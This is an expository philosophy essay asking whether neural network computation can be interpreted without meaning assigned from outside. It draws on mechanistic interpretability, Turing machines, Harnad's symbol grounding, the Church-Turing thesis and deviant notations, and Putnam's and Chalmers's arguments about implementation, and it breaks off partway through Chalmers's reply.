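# Whether neural network computation can be interpreted without a meaning assigned from outside

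## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

An artificial neural network turns one list of numbers into another through many small arithmetic steps, carried out in units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a stored number (a weight), adds up the results and another stored number (a bias), and applies a simple fixed function to the total. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on networks with billions of weights, which are set by a training procedure rather than chosen by programmers. As Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), people therefore specify how a network learns but not what it learns. Anyone with access to the network can read every number in it. It is much less clear whether the numbers mean anything, and whether people have to give them a meaning before they can explain what the network does.

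A network small enough to run by hand shows where the difficulty lies. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, give one with two inputs, x1 and x2, two units in the middle, h1 and h2, and one output unit, y. The middle units form what the textbook calls a hidden layer. All three units use the same fixed function, ReLU, which leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative number into 0. With the weights filled in, this is the whole network:

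- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- y = ReLU(h1 − 2 × h2)

Take the input (1, 1). The sum for h1 is 1 + 1 = 2, and ReLU leaves it at 2. The sum for h2 is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which also stays as it is. The output unit then computes 2 − 2 × 1 = 0. The other inputs made of 0s and 1s go the same way:

| Input (x1, x2) | Hidden units (h1, h2) | Output y |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
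| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 0 |

Every step adds, multiplies or replaces negative numbers with zero, and is defined without reference to what the numbers mean. Someone who had never heard of logic or neural networks could fill in the table by hand.

The description is also complete, since it determines the output for any pair of numbers, including pairs nobody has tried. But it would be a strange answer to someone who asked how the network works. They would expect to hear something like that the network computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true, and that h1 counts how many inputs are on, h2 responds only when both are on, and the output unit uses h2 to cancel that case. Some of this explanation is still about numbers, but some is about statements and truth, which don't appear in the three equations. It is not obvious where the explanation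 stops being arithmetic, or whether it has to go beyond arithmetic at all.

Jurafsky and Martin's own account moves from geometry to representation. They observe that the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) end up at the same point, (1, 0), in the hidden layer. A straight line can now separate the cases with output 1 from the cases with output 0, which no straight line can do on the original inputs. (Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that, for this reason, a single unit of an older type, the perceptron, cannot compute exclusive or.) Jurafsky and Martin then add that one can view the hidden layer as forming a representation of the input. A representation, as philosophers use the word, is *about* something else.

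The puzzle is sharper for large networks. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare the researcher to a physicist who knows every particle and force exactly and can move each atom at will. Researchers can repeat every experiment on a network perfectly and change any number in it mid-run, but they still don't understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis: what a system computes and why, which algorithm and representations it uses, and how some material carries the algorithm out. On their account, people know essentially everything about how a network's matrix multiplications run on hardware, but much less about its algorithm or its goal.

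Length is surely part of the trouble, since nobody can read a billion weights, but it may not be all of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi tie understanding to compression. They say a good explanation is shorter than the data and lets us reproduce them. However, they add that a zip file is also shorter than the original, and it isn't obvious that having one helps anyone understand more.

### The basic terms

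*Syntax* covers the properties of symbols or states, and the rules for changing them, that one can state without saying what anything means. The three equations and the table are syntax. *Semantics* is an assignment of meanings. Someone who reads 1 as "true" and 0 as "false" has given the tiny network a semantics, or the beginnings of one. Saying that a machine "follows rules" can blur the difference between syntax and semantics. To avoid this, *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) uses a distinction from Wittgenstein, who held that following a rule requires understanding it, while acting in accordance with it does not. The tiny network acts in accordance with the rule for exclusive or, and its equations don't require it to understand anything.

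In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the meaning of a formal system's symbols could belong to the system itself rather than being "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", a phrase quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024). *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) states the same requirement in terms of states that are meaningful independently of how outside agents, such as humans, interpret them. An *external semantics* fails this requirement because an interpreter supplies it, and neither the system's structure nor its training nor its use fixes it. The tiny network has a structure, but it has no training history because Jurafsky and Martin stipulated its weights, and its use is whatever somebody connects it to. Trained networks have more that could fix a meaning, so a result about the tiny network does not automatically apply to them.

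A unit's *activation* is the number it takes on a given input. A layer's activations together form a vector, or list of numbers, such as (2, 1) for the hidden layer on the input (1, 1). If that vector means something, it is a *vehicle*, the state that carries the meaning. Its *content* is what the state is about, perhaps the fact that both inputs are on. A vehicle can have properties that its content lacks. For example, the printed word "dog" is made of ink and has three letters, unlike the animal it refers to.

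Researchers often blur the two by using the word "feature" for both. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) complain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that a feature is sometimes a part of the network, such as a neuron (a single unit) or a direction in the space of activations, and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Later papers still use the word both ways. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) defines a feature as a pattern in the input data that a layer encodes, and uses "feature vector" for the direction that encodes it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) puts features inside the network, and lists four things called features: single neurons, directions, elements of a learned dictionary of directions, and nodes in a diagram of the network's working parts. Barez and colleagues combine the two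 senses, defining a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts a concept and causally matters to it.

These differences are harmless in most laboratory work, but they cause a problem when we ask where meaning comes from. Someone who uses "feature" for a content has already assumed that the network's states have contents. So it is better to use *feature* for the vehicle, a direction or pattern in activation space that researchers treat as a unit of explanation, and leave open whether it has a content.

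### What mechanistic interpretability does

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what neural networks do by finding the mechanisms inside them. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines the field as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that humans can understand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes two approaches. In the first, researchers break the network into parts, guess what each part does, and test the guess. In the second, they start with a concept and look for the parts that correspond to it.

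Researchers have three basic tools, and each works on the tiny network. The simplest is a *probe*, a small classifier that they train to predict some property of the input from the network's activations. A probe that used only h1 could learn to detect whether both inputs are 1, because h1 equals 2 only in that row of the table.

A probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information the probe finds, so researchers also *intervene*, which means they change an activation during a run and observe the output. On the input (1, 1), lowering h1 from 2 to 1 or 0 leaves the output at 0, but lowering h2 from 1 to 0 raises the output from 0 to 2, a value it never takes in the table. Both units carry the information that both inputs are on, but in this run only the information in h2 affects the output.

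Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) devote much of their argument in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* to gaps of this kind. They cite work in which models encoded linguistic properties that their training task did not need. They also warn that although a successful intervention establishes that a part matters, several accounts of what the part does may fit the same effect. In large networks, later parts can also compensate for damage from the intervention.

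The remaining tool is to *decompose* activations, or rewrite each vector as a sum of features. Researchers turned to it because single neurons in large networks often respond to several seemingly unrelated things. In the tiny network, take the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) as features. The hidden vector (2, 1) is then the sum of both features, (1, 0) is the first feature alone, and (0, 0) contains neither. The feature (1, 0) is therefore present when at least one input is on, and the feature (1, 1) is present when both are. The output equals the amount of the first feature minus the amount of the second.

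This is a small *distributed representation*, in which each content is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many patterns. Here, the direction (1, 1) runs across both units, and h1 is part of both directions. In a large network nobody can pick out the directions by eye, so a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns a set of them. Hu and colleagues stress that this set is not the only possible one.

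### Two senses of "interpretable"

When philosophers call a system interpretable, they usually mean that someone can assign it a systematic meaning under which its behavior is consistently correct. We can interpret the tiny network this way without looking at its hidden layer. If we read 1 as "true" and 0 as "false", every row of the table is a correct line in the truth table for exclusive or.

AI researchers call a system interpretable when people can understand how it works, but they describe that understanding in different ways. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) reports that the computer scientist Zachary Lipton distinguishes the transparency of a model itself from the explanations people give of its decisions after training. Sharkey and colleagues judge whether people understand a network's decisions by whether they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict what it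 will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach another practical goal such as controlling it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that the best explanation depends on who wants it, since people bring different concepts and need different degrees of precision.

A language model is interpretable in the philosophers' sense but not in the researchers'. Its inputs and outputs can be systematically read as English sentences, well enough that people hold conversations with it, but nobody can yet explain in any detail how it produces most of its outputs. The reverse case would be a network whose workings people understood without assigning any meaning to its states. A large part of the question is whether such a network could exist.

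Whether anyone can interpret a neural network without a meaning assigned from outside is therefore two questions. In the philosophers' sense, to interpret is to assign meanings, so the question is whether anything about the network favours one assignment over others. In the researchers' sense, the question is whether understanding a mechanism requires assigning meanings and, if so, whether those meanings must come from outside. Someone could consistently hold that nothing in a network fixes what its states mean and that people can still explain the network well.

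### Four things an interpreter might supply

The phrase "a meaning from outside" is also too broad. An outside interpreter might supply the coding of inputs and outputs, the grouping of internal states into variables, the contents of those variables, or labels in words. Someone may think that interpreting a network requires one of these from outside but not the others.

The *coding* specifies what the numbers at the network's inputs and outputs stand for. If 1 stands for "true" and 0 for "false", the tiny network computes exclusive or. If 1 stands for "false" and 0 for "true", the same weights compute a different function, whose output is "true" exactly when both inputs have the same truth value. If 1 stands for an odd number and 0 for an even one, the same weights compute whether the sum of two numbers is odd.

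*Grouping* means sorting the values inside the network into the variables of an algorithm, and there is more than one way to do it. On the four inputs in the table, the hidden layer takes only the values (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). If we treat h1 and h2 as separate variables, the algorithm counts and then corrects the count. If we use the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) as the variables, the algorithm subtracts "both" from "at least one". We can also group (0, 0) and (2, 1) together as "same" and treat (1, 0) as "different", in which case the hidden layer has already computed the answer and the output unit only passes it on.

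All of these groupings fit all four runs. A *high-level variable* is a quantity in a proposed algorithm that researchers look for in the activations, and an *alignment map* is the function that translates activations into its values. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition, because mechanisms in biology and neuroscience exist at many levels and the goals of the research decide which level matters. Hu and colleagues prefer to treat each choice of unit as a hypothesis that evidence from neighbouring levels can support or undermine.

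Suppose that someone has settled on a grouping, and that h2 is a variable with the values 0 and 1. This leaves open its *content*, which is what h2 is about, if anything. It might be about whether both inputs are 1, or whether their sum is greater than 1. It might also be the digit to carry when adding two binary digits, in which case y is the digit to write down. All three fit the table. A new input can separate some of them. On (2, 0), h2 is again 1 although neither input is 1, which rules out "both inputs are 1" but not "the sum is greater than 1". That test counts only if the network could properly receive (2, 0) as an input, which depends on its use. The carry digit and "both inputs are 1" agree on every pair of binary digits, but someone who had already fixed the coding, and said that the inputs are binary digits, would have a reason to prefer the carry digit. One has to work out, rather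 than assume, how far the contents inside a network follow from a coding of its inputs and outputs.

A *label* is a description in ordinary words, such as "both-on detector" for h2. Changing a label does not change the content. A researcher could translate the label into Danish, or replace it with a serial number, and h2 would still be about whatever it was about before, or about nothing. The two are easy to confuse because people can hardly mention a content without putting it into words. Barez and colleagues allow for contents without labels, since they define a concept as a reusable unit of information, which need not have any natural description in human terms. Labels can also fit badly, as with the feature in the title of *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a paper that treats the relation between features and human concepts as still to be determined. In a milder case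 from the tiny network, "at least one input is on" is a fair label for h1, which is above zero in exactly those rows, but the label omits that h1 is 2 in one of them.

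## Turing's account: symbols whose shapes are arbitrary

Someone can fill in the tiny network's table without knowing what any of its numbers mean. Alan Turing built a general theory of calculation on similar facts in 1936, when a "computer" was still a person who did calculations for a living. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a mechanical method could decide if any given statement of formal logic was provable. To show that no such method exists, Turing first had to define "mechanical method" exactly, which he did by asking what a person with pencil and paper can do.

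The person works on squared paper, with at most one symbol in each square. Rescorla (2007), in *Church’s Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, sets out five conditions that Turing places on the work, using a summary by the philosopher Wilfried Sieg:

- What the person does next depends only on the symbols in view and on the person's "state of mind".
- The person can recognise only a fixed, finite number of arrangements of symbols at a glance.
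- Only finitely many states of mind matter to the calculation.
- The person can change only symbols that are in view.
- The person can shift attention only to squares within a fixed distance of the ones already in view.

Turing justifies these conditions by the limits of human perception and memory. With infinitely many symbols, for example, some would differ too little for anyone to tell them apart. "State of mind" seems an odd term in a theory of mechanical work, and Rescorla complains that Turing leaves it ill-defined, but Turing also offers a way to do without it. The person could stop at any point, leave a note with instructions for continuing, and forget everything else. This note, which is just more writing, would replace the state of mind.

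A Turing machine is an abstract model of this person. It has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, finitely many states, and a finite table of rules. Turing argued that such a machine can reproduce anything a person does under the five conditions, none of which concerns what a symbol means.

### Adding one, step by step

A Turing machine that adds one to a binary number needs only one working state. Its head starts on the last digit.

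- If the square holds 1, write 0, move one square to the left and apply the rules again.
- If the square holds 0, write 1 and stop.
- If the square is blank, write 1 and stop.

Suppose the tape holds 1011, which is binary for eleven (8 + 2 + 1). The last digit is 1, so the machine writes 0 and moves left. The next digit is also 1, so it does the same. The third is 0, so the machine writes 1 and stops. The tape now holds 1100, which is twelve. The rule for blanks matters only when every digit is 1. Given 111, which is seven, the machine changes each digit to 0, moves left onto a blank square and writes 1 there. This leaves 1000, which is eight.

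The machine's rules pair shapes with movements and other shapes. Nothing in them corresponds to "carry" or "number", although a schoolteacher would say that the machine carries the one.

Now write Q wherever the rules or the tape have 1, and P wherever they have 0. The first rule becomes "if the square holds Q, write P, move one square to the left and apply the rules again", and the other two change in the same way. The runs go like this:

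| Steps taken | Original tape | Tape with new symbols | Head is on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1011 | QPQQ | fourth square |
| 1 | 1010 | QPQP | third square |
| 2 | 1000 | QPPP | second square |
| 3 | 1100 | QQPP | second square, stopped |

The two machines make the same moves on every input, and if one stops, the other stops at the same step. If the tapes match before a step, the heads read matching symbols, so matching rules apply and the tapes match afterwards. The two runs therefore differ only in the shapes of their symbols.

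The shapes are arbitrary in the sense that any two marks will do if the head can tell them apart. Holes in a card or voltages in a chip would also work. The marks must differ because if P replaced both 0 and 1, two rules would give conflicting instructions for the same square, and the rules would no longer define a machine.

Harnad (1994), in *Computation Is Just Interpretable Symbol Manipulation*, calls this property implementation independence and includes it in his definition of computation. He also requires the symbols' shapes to be arbitrary in relation to what they can mean. The sign "=" neither resembles equality nor is causally connected to it. Harnad imagines a machine that could work out 2 + 2 only while someone connected it to two pairs of things. He thinks the machine would hardly be computing the sum, because it would just be an instance of the sum. A general method has to work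 the same way whatever the symbols stand for, or it would need a special case for every subject.

### Harnad's definition of a symbol system

Turing described machines but did not define the wider class of things to which they belong. Philosophers and cognitive scientists later wanted such a definition, partly because many of them thought the mind belonged to the same class. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) combines ideas from their work and from the founders of computing theory into a definition with eight parts. The add-one machine is a useful test for each part.

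| Harnad's criterion | The add-one machine |
|---|---|
| 1. There are physical tokens with arbitrary shapes | Yes: the marks 0 and 1, or P and Q |
| 2. Explicit rules govern what happens to them | Only if someone writes the rules down for the machine to consult |
| 3. The rules are themselves tokens or strings of tokens | The same |
| 4. The rules respond only to shape | Yes |
| 5. The work consists in combining and recombining tokens | Yes, in a small way: it makes new strings of digits from old ones |
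| 6. Some tokens are basic | Yes: single digits |
| 7. Others are composite | Yes: 1011 |
| 8. The whole system and all its parts can bear a systematic meaning | Yes: each digit counts for twice the one to its right |

The second and third criteria exclude machines that behave as the rules require but do not contain the rules. Suppose an engineer builds the add-one machine out of levers, so that a 1 under the head trips a lever that writes 0. The machine behaves exactly as the rules require, but the rules are not written anywhere in it. Harnad's example is a thermostat. We can describe it as following the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", but that rule is not written in any part of it. He takes from Wittgenstein the distinction, already used for the tiny network, between following a rule and acting in accordance with one.

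A *universal* Turing machine does meet these criteria. Its tape holds a description of another machine, and at each step it looks up the relevant line and does what that machine would do. If the three add-one rules are on its tape, they are strings of tokens like everything else there. An ordinary stored-program computer works on the same principle. So the lever-built machine and the universal machine can turn 1011 into 1100 through the same sequence of tapes, but only the universal machine meets all of Harnad's criteria for a symbol system.

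Harnad's 1994 paper describes computation more briefly as implementation-independent, systematically interpretable symbol manipulation. This version drops explicit rules but keeps interpretability, which Harnad admits is controversial because meaning plays no part in the usual formal definitions. When students learn arithmetic as a formal system, "+" and "=" are undefined terms, and no step in a proof may appeal to what they mean. Harnad replies that the exercise would be pointless if the symbols didn't also behave just as plus and equals should. He therefore calls interpretability a criterion of computation, if not strictly part of the definition.

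### Why the whole system has to make sense

It is easy to give a meaning to one piece of a system. Harnad's examples are a thermostat and a system with two states, which we may read as "Life is like a bagel" and "Life is not like a bagel". We can swap those two readings without any problem. In English, by contrast, if we swapped the meanings of "true" and "false", or of "if" and "not", most of what people have written would stop making sense unless we changed the meaning of every other word to fit. Harnad thinks this rigidity separates serious symbol systems from trivial ones. He allows a few exceptions that logicians can prove. In elementary logic, for example, we can swap "and" with "or" if we also swap "true" with "false". The tiny network, which computed exclusive-or under one coding and its opposite under another, is a case of that kind.

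The add-one machine shows that a reading can work for nearly every input and still fail. Suppose we keep the machine the same but read the mark 0 as one and the mark 1 as zero. The input 1011 now stands for 0100, which is four, and the output 1100 stands for 0011, which is three. The machine seems to subtract one, and this also works for two and for a thousand. But it fails for zero, which we could write as 1 or as 11. The machine turns 1 into 10, now meaning one, and turns 11 into 100, now meaning three. The result of subtracting one from zero shouldn't depend on how many digits we use to write zero. Under the ordinary reading, extra zeros at the front never change the answer. Someone who tried only a few positive numbers would have no reason to prefer one reading to the other.

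Exact rules can also produce strings that nobody can interpret. Suppose a system uses the letters P, Q and R and has two rules. The first replaces PQ with RRP wherever it occurs, and the second puts a Q on the front of any string that ends in R and doesn't contain PQ. Starting from PQR, we get RRPR, then QRRPR, then QQRRPR, and so on forever. These rules are as exact as the rules of arithmetic, and a Turing machine could apply them. Harnad thinks that if such a process counts as computation at all, it is trivial computation. He compares it with monkeys at typewriters who type by strict rules instead of at random, and who would hit on hardly any systems that could be deciphered.

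I​t is harder to be uninterpretable than this suggests, however. List every string of Ps, Qs and Rs, shorter ones first and alphabetically within each length, and let each string stand for its place in the list. P is 1, Q is 2, R is 3, PP is 4. The two rules now describe an operation on numbers, and every step comes out correct. Harnad could say that this reading is arbitrary, since another ordering of the list would have done as well. But the same trick works on the strings of ordinary arithmetic, which he counts as the best example of a system with a nearly unique meaning. To keep the contrast he needs to say which interpretations really make sense of a system and which merely renumber it. He leaves that open, and writes only that a wall would not count as a serious computer *if* someone can work out the distinction formally. (Whether walls and other ordinary objects compute is a question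 about what makes a physical process a computation.)

For a system to count as computing, Harnad requires only that a systematic interpretation of it exists, even if no one ever finds it. A human interpretation is only our evidence that the system is computing. Harnad does think that whatever meaning the symbols have comes from interpreters, which is his symbol grounding problem, but the machine doesn't need an interpreter to run or to count as a computer.

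### What the Church-Turing thesis claims

Turing's machines matter because, if the Church-Turing thesis is true, no other mechanical method can do more. In the common formulation given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), the thesis is that a Turing machine can carry out every effective computation. A method is effective if a person can follow it by rote, without insight or luck, and get the answer after finitely many steps. Alonzo Church and Turing reached the thesis independently in the mid-1930s.

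The thesis ties an informal idea to an exact one, so nobody can prove it as they would a theorem of arithmetic. Harnad calls it a conjecture with evidence in its favour. The main evidence is that mathematicians who tried to define mechanical calculation in very different-looking ways all ended up with the same functions. According to an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, the thesis allows mathematicians to replace the vague statement that there is an effective method for some function with a formal statement about that function. They can refute a formal statement, which is how Turing could show that a method does not exist.

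Rescorla stresses that Turing's five conditions describe human beings doing mechanical work, though people often take the thesis to cover much more. A machine that prints any number of symbols at once, an example he takes from the logician Robin Gandy, would not fit the conditions, but it would not count against Turing's analysis either. The conditions also don't rule out a person who "just knows" the values of some uncomputable function. Turing would conclude only that such a person wasn't computing.

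Copeland, in *The Broad Conception of Computation*, argues that neither Turing nor Church held that machines in general can compute only what Turing machines can, and that philosophers of mind have wrongly assumed they did. *Turing* (2002), in the Routledge Encyclopaedia of The Philosophy of Science, replies that Copeland overlooks Church's wording, which covered every machine with a finite definition. The dispute is about which computing devices the Church-Turing thesis covers, and even the wider reading would not imply that everything in nature is computing.

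Harnad gives the physical version of the thesis its own name to keep these claims apart. He accepts this version, on which computation can reproduce whatever a physical system does as closely as we like. He distinguishes a weak form, in which physical systems are formally equivalent to computers, from a strong form, in which they are nothing more than computers. A computer can calculate where a planet will be next year, but that doesn't mean the planet is calculating.

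The thesis is also about functions, which are pairings of inputs with outputs, and doesn't specify how they are computed. Someone could add one to the binary number 1011 by drawing eleven strokes, drawing one more, and counting them all in binary. This person and the add-one machine compute the same function, but their methods have almost nothing in common. So if a neural network and a program agree on every input, the Church-Turing thesis gives no reason to think that the program describes what happens inside the network.

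### Machines work on strings, and functions on numbers need a notation

The machine turns strings into strings. Since numbers are not marks on a tape, it "adds one" only if we say which strings stand for which numbers.

Rescorla shows that textbooks differ on which number a row of strokes stands for. A machine that doubles a row of strokes computes 2*n* if *n* strokes stand for the number *n*. Many authors want a numeral for zero that isn't just an empty tape, so they let *n* + 1 strokes stand for *n*, and then the same machine computes 2*n* + 1. Others use the extra stroke for inputs but not for outputs, and then it computes 2*n* + 2. So "this machine computes this function" is short for a statement about a machine, a function and a notation.

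These differences are minor, because the three conventions agree on which functions machines can compute. More peculiar notations can change which functions are computable, and the standard example of an uncomputable function shows how. Programs are strings, so we can number them. The *halting function* gives 1 for the number *n* if program *n* eventually stops when its input is its own number, and 0 if it runs forever. No program computes this function. If one did, we could write a program *q* that runs it on *n*, then runs forever if the result is 1 and stops if the result is 0. Given its own number, *q* would stop if and only if it did not stop, which is a contradiction. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) presents an argument of this kind and examines the common practice of crediting the result to Turing's 1936 paper.

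Now for the trick, which the philosopher Stewart Shapiro published in 1982 and which Shapiro, Snyder and Samuels (2022), in *Computability, Notation, and de re Knowledge of Numbers*, explain again with the truths of arithmetic in place of halting programs. List the numbers of all programs that halt and, separately, of all those that don't. Let the even numerals name the numbers in the first list, in order, and let the odd numerals name the numbers in the second. Suppose, just for illustration, that among the first eight programs 0, 2, 3 and 7 halt. Then the notation begins like this:

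| Program's number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it halt? | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Its numeral in the new notation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 6 |

In this notation, a very simple machine computes the halting function. It reads the last digit of the numeral, writes 1 if the digit is even and 0 if it is odd, and stops. Every number has exactly one numeral, and the machine follows all of Turing's rules.

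Nobody could use this notation, because to ask about program 7 we would have to know that its numeral is 6, and we could know that only if we already knew that program 7 halts. The notation contains all the answers, and the machine only reads them off. In *Deviant Encodings*, Copeland and Proudfoot (2003) describe several related techniques in which the way the input or output is written lets a Turing machine solve the halting problem. They conclude that anyone who uses Turing machines to define the computable functions needs a way to exclude such notations.

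Rescorla's central point is that Turing's five conditions can't rule out deviant notations, because they concern what people do with symbols, not how symbols relate to numbers. Someone who checks the last digit of a numeral satisfies all five, whatever number the numeral stands for. On this argument, Turing showed at most that his machines can perform every mechanical operation on *strings*. To extend that result to functions on numbers, and so to the Church-Turing thesis as textbooks state it, we must say something about what the strings stand for. Semantics is then part of the foundation of the theory of computation, although it plays no role in the running of any machine.

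Two simple fixes to the definition of computability fail. The first calls a function computable if a machine computes it in at least one notation. By Rescorla's construction, this makes every function with only finitely many different values computable, including the halting function. The second requires that machines compute the function in every notation, which rules out even adding one. Shapiro proved that the only functions that meet this requirement are those that, apart from finitely many exceptions, either always give the same value or return their input unchanged.

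### Which notations are acceptable

Rescorla proposes a better repair, which is to allow only notations that come with a mechanical procedure for working out which number a numeral stands for. This excludes the halting notation but allows unary, binary and Roman numerals. The restriction also fills the gap in the argument for the thesis. If a person can compute a function on numbers and is given a row of strokes, she can mechanically work out which number it stands for, compute the function, and write the answer in strokes. The whole process is then a mechanical operation on strings, so Turing's argument applies to it.

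Rescorla argues that Turing's account therefore no longer gives an *analysis* of computing with numbers. The account was supposed to explain what it is to compute one number from another, but it now relies on the idea of computing a number from a numeral, which makes it circular. Rescorla still thinks the Church-Turing thesis is true, and that the circularity affects only the claim to have explained the concept in simpler terms.

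Shapiro tried to avoid the circle by looking only at strings. He calls a notation acceptable if we can count in it, meaning that a machine can get from the numeral for any number to the numeral for the next one. Counting in the halting notation goes 0, 1, 2, 4, 3, 5, 7, 6, and no machine could continue the series, since we could use its output to work out which programs halt. If we can count in two notations, we can translate between them by counting in both in parallel.

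Rescorla concedes that this is a large improvement, since counting is much of what numerals are for. But he argues that what we really want is to be able to read a notation, and that being able to count in it is usually a result of that. To show this, he constructs a notation in which some numbers have many numerals. Each numeral gives a position in a grid, where each row starts with a different member of an uncomputable set and goes up by one at every place. Adding one is easy, because we just move one place along the row. But to know which number we have reached, we would need to know the row's first number, and no mechanical method can find it in general. The example does not refute Shapiro's result, which covers only notations with one numeral per number.

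In *Deviant encodings and Turing's analysis of computability* (2010), Copeland and Proudfoot defend Turing against the charge of circularity. They rely on a principle, quoted by Shapiro and colleagues, that they call Turing's Notational Thesis: whatever a human computer can do with numbers, a human computer who writes them as strokes can do equally well. Rescorla had already asked why proposals like this should privilege strokes. If a notation is acceptable because it can be translated into strokes, why not because it can be translated into the halting notation?

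Shapiro and colleagues answer that a row of strokes shows which number it stands for, because it has that many strokes in it. They borrow from Saul Kripke the idea of a "buck-stopper", an expression after which it makes no sense to go on asking "but which number is that?" In practice strokes work badly as buck-stoppers, since the fourth power of 52 would take more than seven million of them and a reader would still ask which number it was. But Turing's theory already ignores limits of time, paper and patience, and someone without those limits would not need to ask.

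This seems right to me as a reason for preferring strokes, but it fits poorly with Harnad's requirement that shapes be arbitrary in relation to their meanings. Any mark can serve as a stroke, but the number of strokes is not arbitrary, which is why the notation is easy to read.

One could also say that machines compute functions only on strings, not on numbers. Shapiro wrote in 1982 that this is true "strictly speaking". Rescorla grants that strings raise no similar problem, because what counts as an instance of a string is part of what the string is. A row of three strokes, for example, could hardly be an instance of some other string. But he thinks it absurd to deny that schoolchildren compute with numbers when they multiply by the method they learned, even though they do so using numerals.

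If one of these restrictions is correct, it fixes which functions on numbers are computable, which is what Church and Turing needed, but not which function a particular machine computes. All three textbook conventions for strokes are easy to read, count in and translate, so the doubling machine still computes 2*n*, 2*n* + 1 or 2*n* + 2, depending on the convention. A machine's structure excludes some functions. The add-one machine, for instance, never outputs the string it started with, so if each number has one numeral, the same for input and output, it can't be doubling numbers, because twice zero is zero. But its rules don't determine which of the remaining functions it computes. That also depends on a coding of its inputs and outputs, which for a machine like this one comes from the people who use it.

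## What makes a physical process a computation

The definition of a Turing machine lists its states and symbols, but a chip, a brain or a rock has only physical properties such as voltages and temperatures. Anyone who claims that such a system runs a program must therefore say which of its physical states are the program's states. Philosophers say that a physical system *implements* a computation when it carries that computation out. On the simplest account, a system implements a program if we can match its physical states with the program's states so that the physical changes follow the program's steps. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that, on an account like this, a rock implements far too many programs.

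### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

Putnam's argument is about finite automata, which are abstract machines with a finite number of states and rules for which state comes next. His example has two states, A and B, and switches from one to the other at every step. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs the argument, which has roughly these premises:

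1. An ordinary object is never in exactly the same complete physical state at two different times.
2. We may collect any of these complete states into a group and treat the group as one state.
3. An object implements an automaton over some period if the groups succeed one another as the automaton's rules require.

A rock passes through many complete states between 12:00 and 12:07. We can call the set of states from the first minute s1, the set from the second minute s2, and so on.

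| Minute starting at | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rock is in | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | s6 | s7 |
| The automaton is in | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

We can define one physical state, *a*, as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7", and another, *b*, as "s2 or s4 or s6". The rock then alternates between *a* and *b* as the automaton alternates between A and B. The first premise matters because if the rock returned to an earlier state, that state might have to count as A the first time and B the second. Putnam thinks no ordinary object ever returns to an earlier state, because gravitational and electromagnetic signals from natural clocks always reach it. The same method works for any automaton that takes no input, so the rock implements all of them.

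In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind his desk is running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern of molecule movements in the wall has the same structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would run any program. Searle gives no proof, but *The Nature of Physical Computation* (Shagrir, 2022) reports that Copeland later supplied one. Copeland's proof relies on letting the machine's memory cells sit in different parts of the wall at different times.

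Searle cares more about what he thinks explains this. We define a carburettor by its physical effects, so nobody could make one out of pigeons. But we define a computer by an assignment of 0s and 1s, so trained pigeons could peck out the steps of a Turing machine. Searle concludes that syntax is "not intrinsic to physics", meaning that physical states count as symbols only for someone who treats them as symbols. He grants that a tighter definition of computation could probably stop walls from running every program, but doesn't think it would affect this deeper point.

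If Putnam is right, the word "implement" is no longer useful. Shagrir points out that computer scientists work hard to replace slow algorithms with fast ones, although any rock would already be running both. Philosophers who thought a mind is whatever runs the right program would also have to accept that rocks have minds. Putnam and Searle took this as a reason to give up that theory of mind, but one could instead conclude that the simple account of implementation is wrong.

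### Chalmers's reply: what would have happened

Chalmers accepts the first premise. He doesn't contest the second, because he doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural groups of states. He denies the third, arguing that whether an object implements an automaton depends on what it would do in a given state, however it got there, and not only on what it does between 12:00 and 12:07.

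The rock fails this test in two ways. First, it is open to its surroundings, so a little extra heat at 12:03 could have sent it into some state outside both groups. Putnam argued that if the rock is in *a*, it must next be in *b*, but his argument uses information about the surroundings during the following minute, which Chalmers says he isn't entitled to use. Second, Putnam matched the rock only to the states the automaton visits on one run, so nothing in the rock corresponds to the states it doesn't visit. Suppose the automaton's rules also say that C leads to D and D leads back to C. We can't identify a physical state of the rock that corresponds to C and would have led to one corresponding to D.

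It takes very little to repair the argument, however, as Chalmers himself shows. Add a clock, meaning any part that reliably goes through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, meaning any part that stays wherever someone sets it. We can then assign the automaton's states like this:

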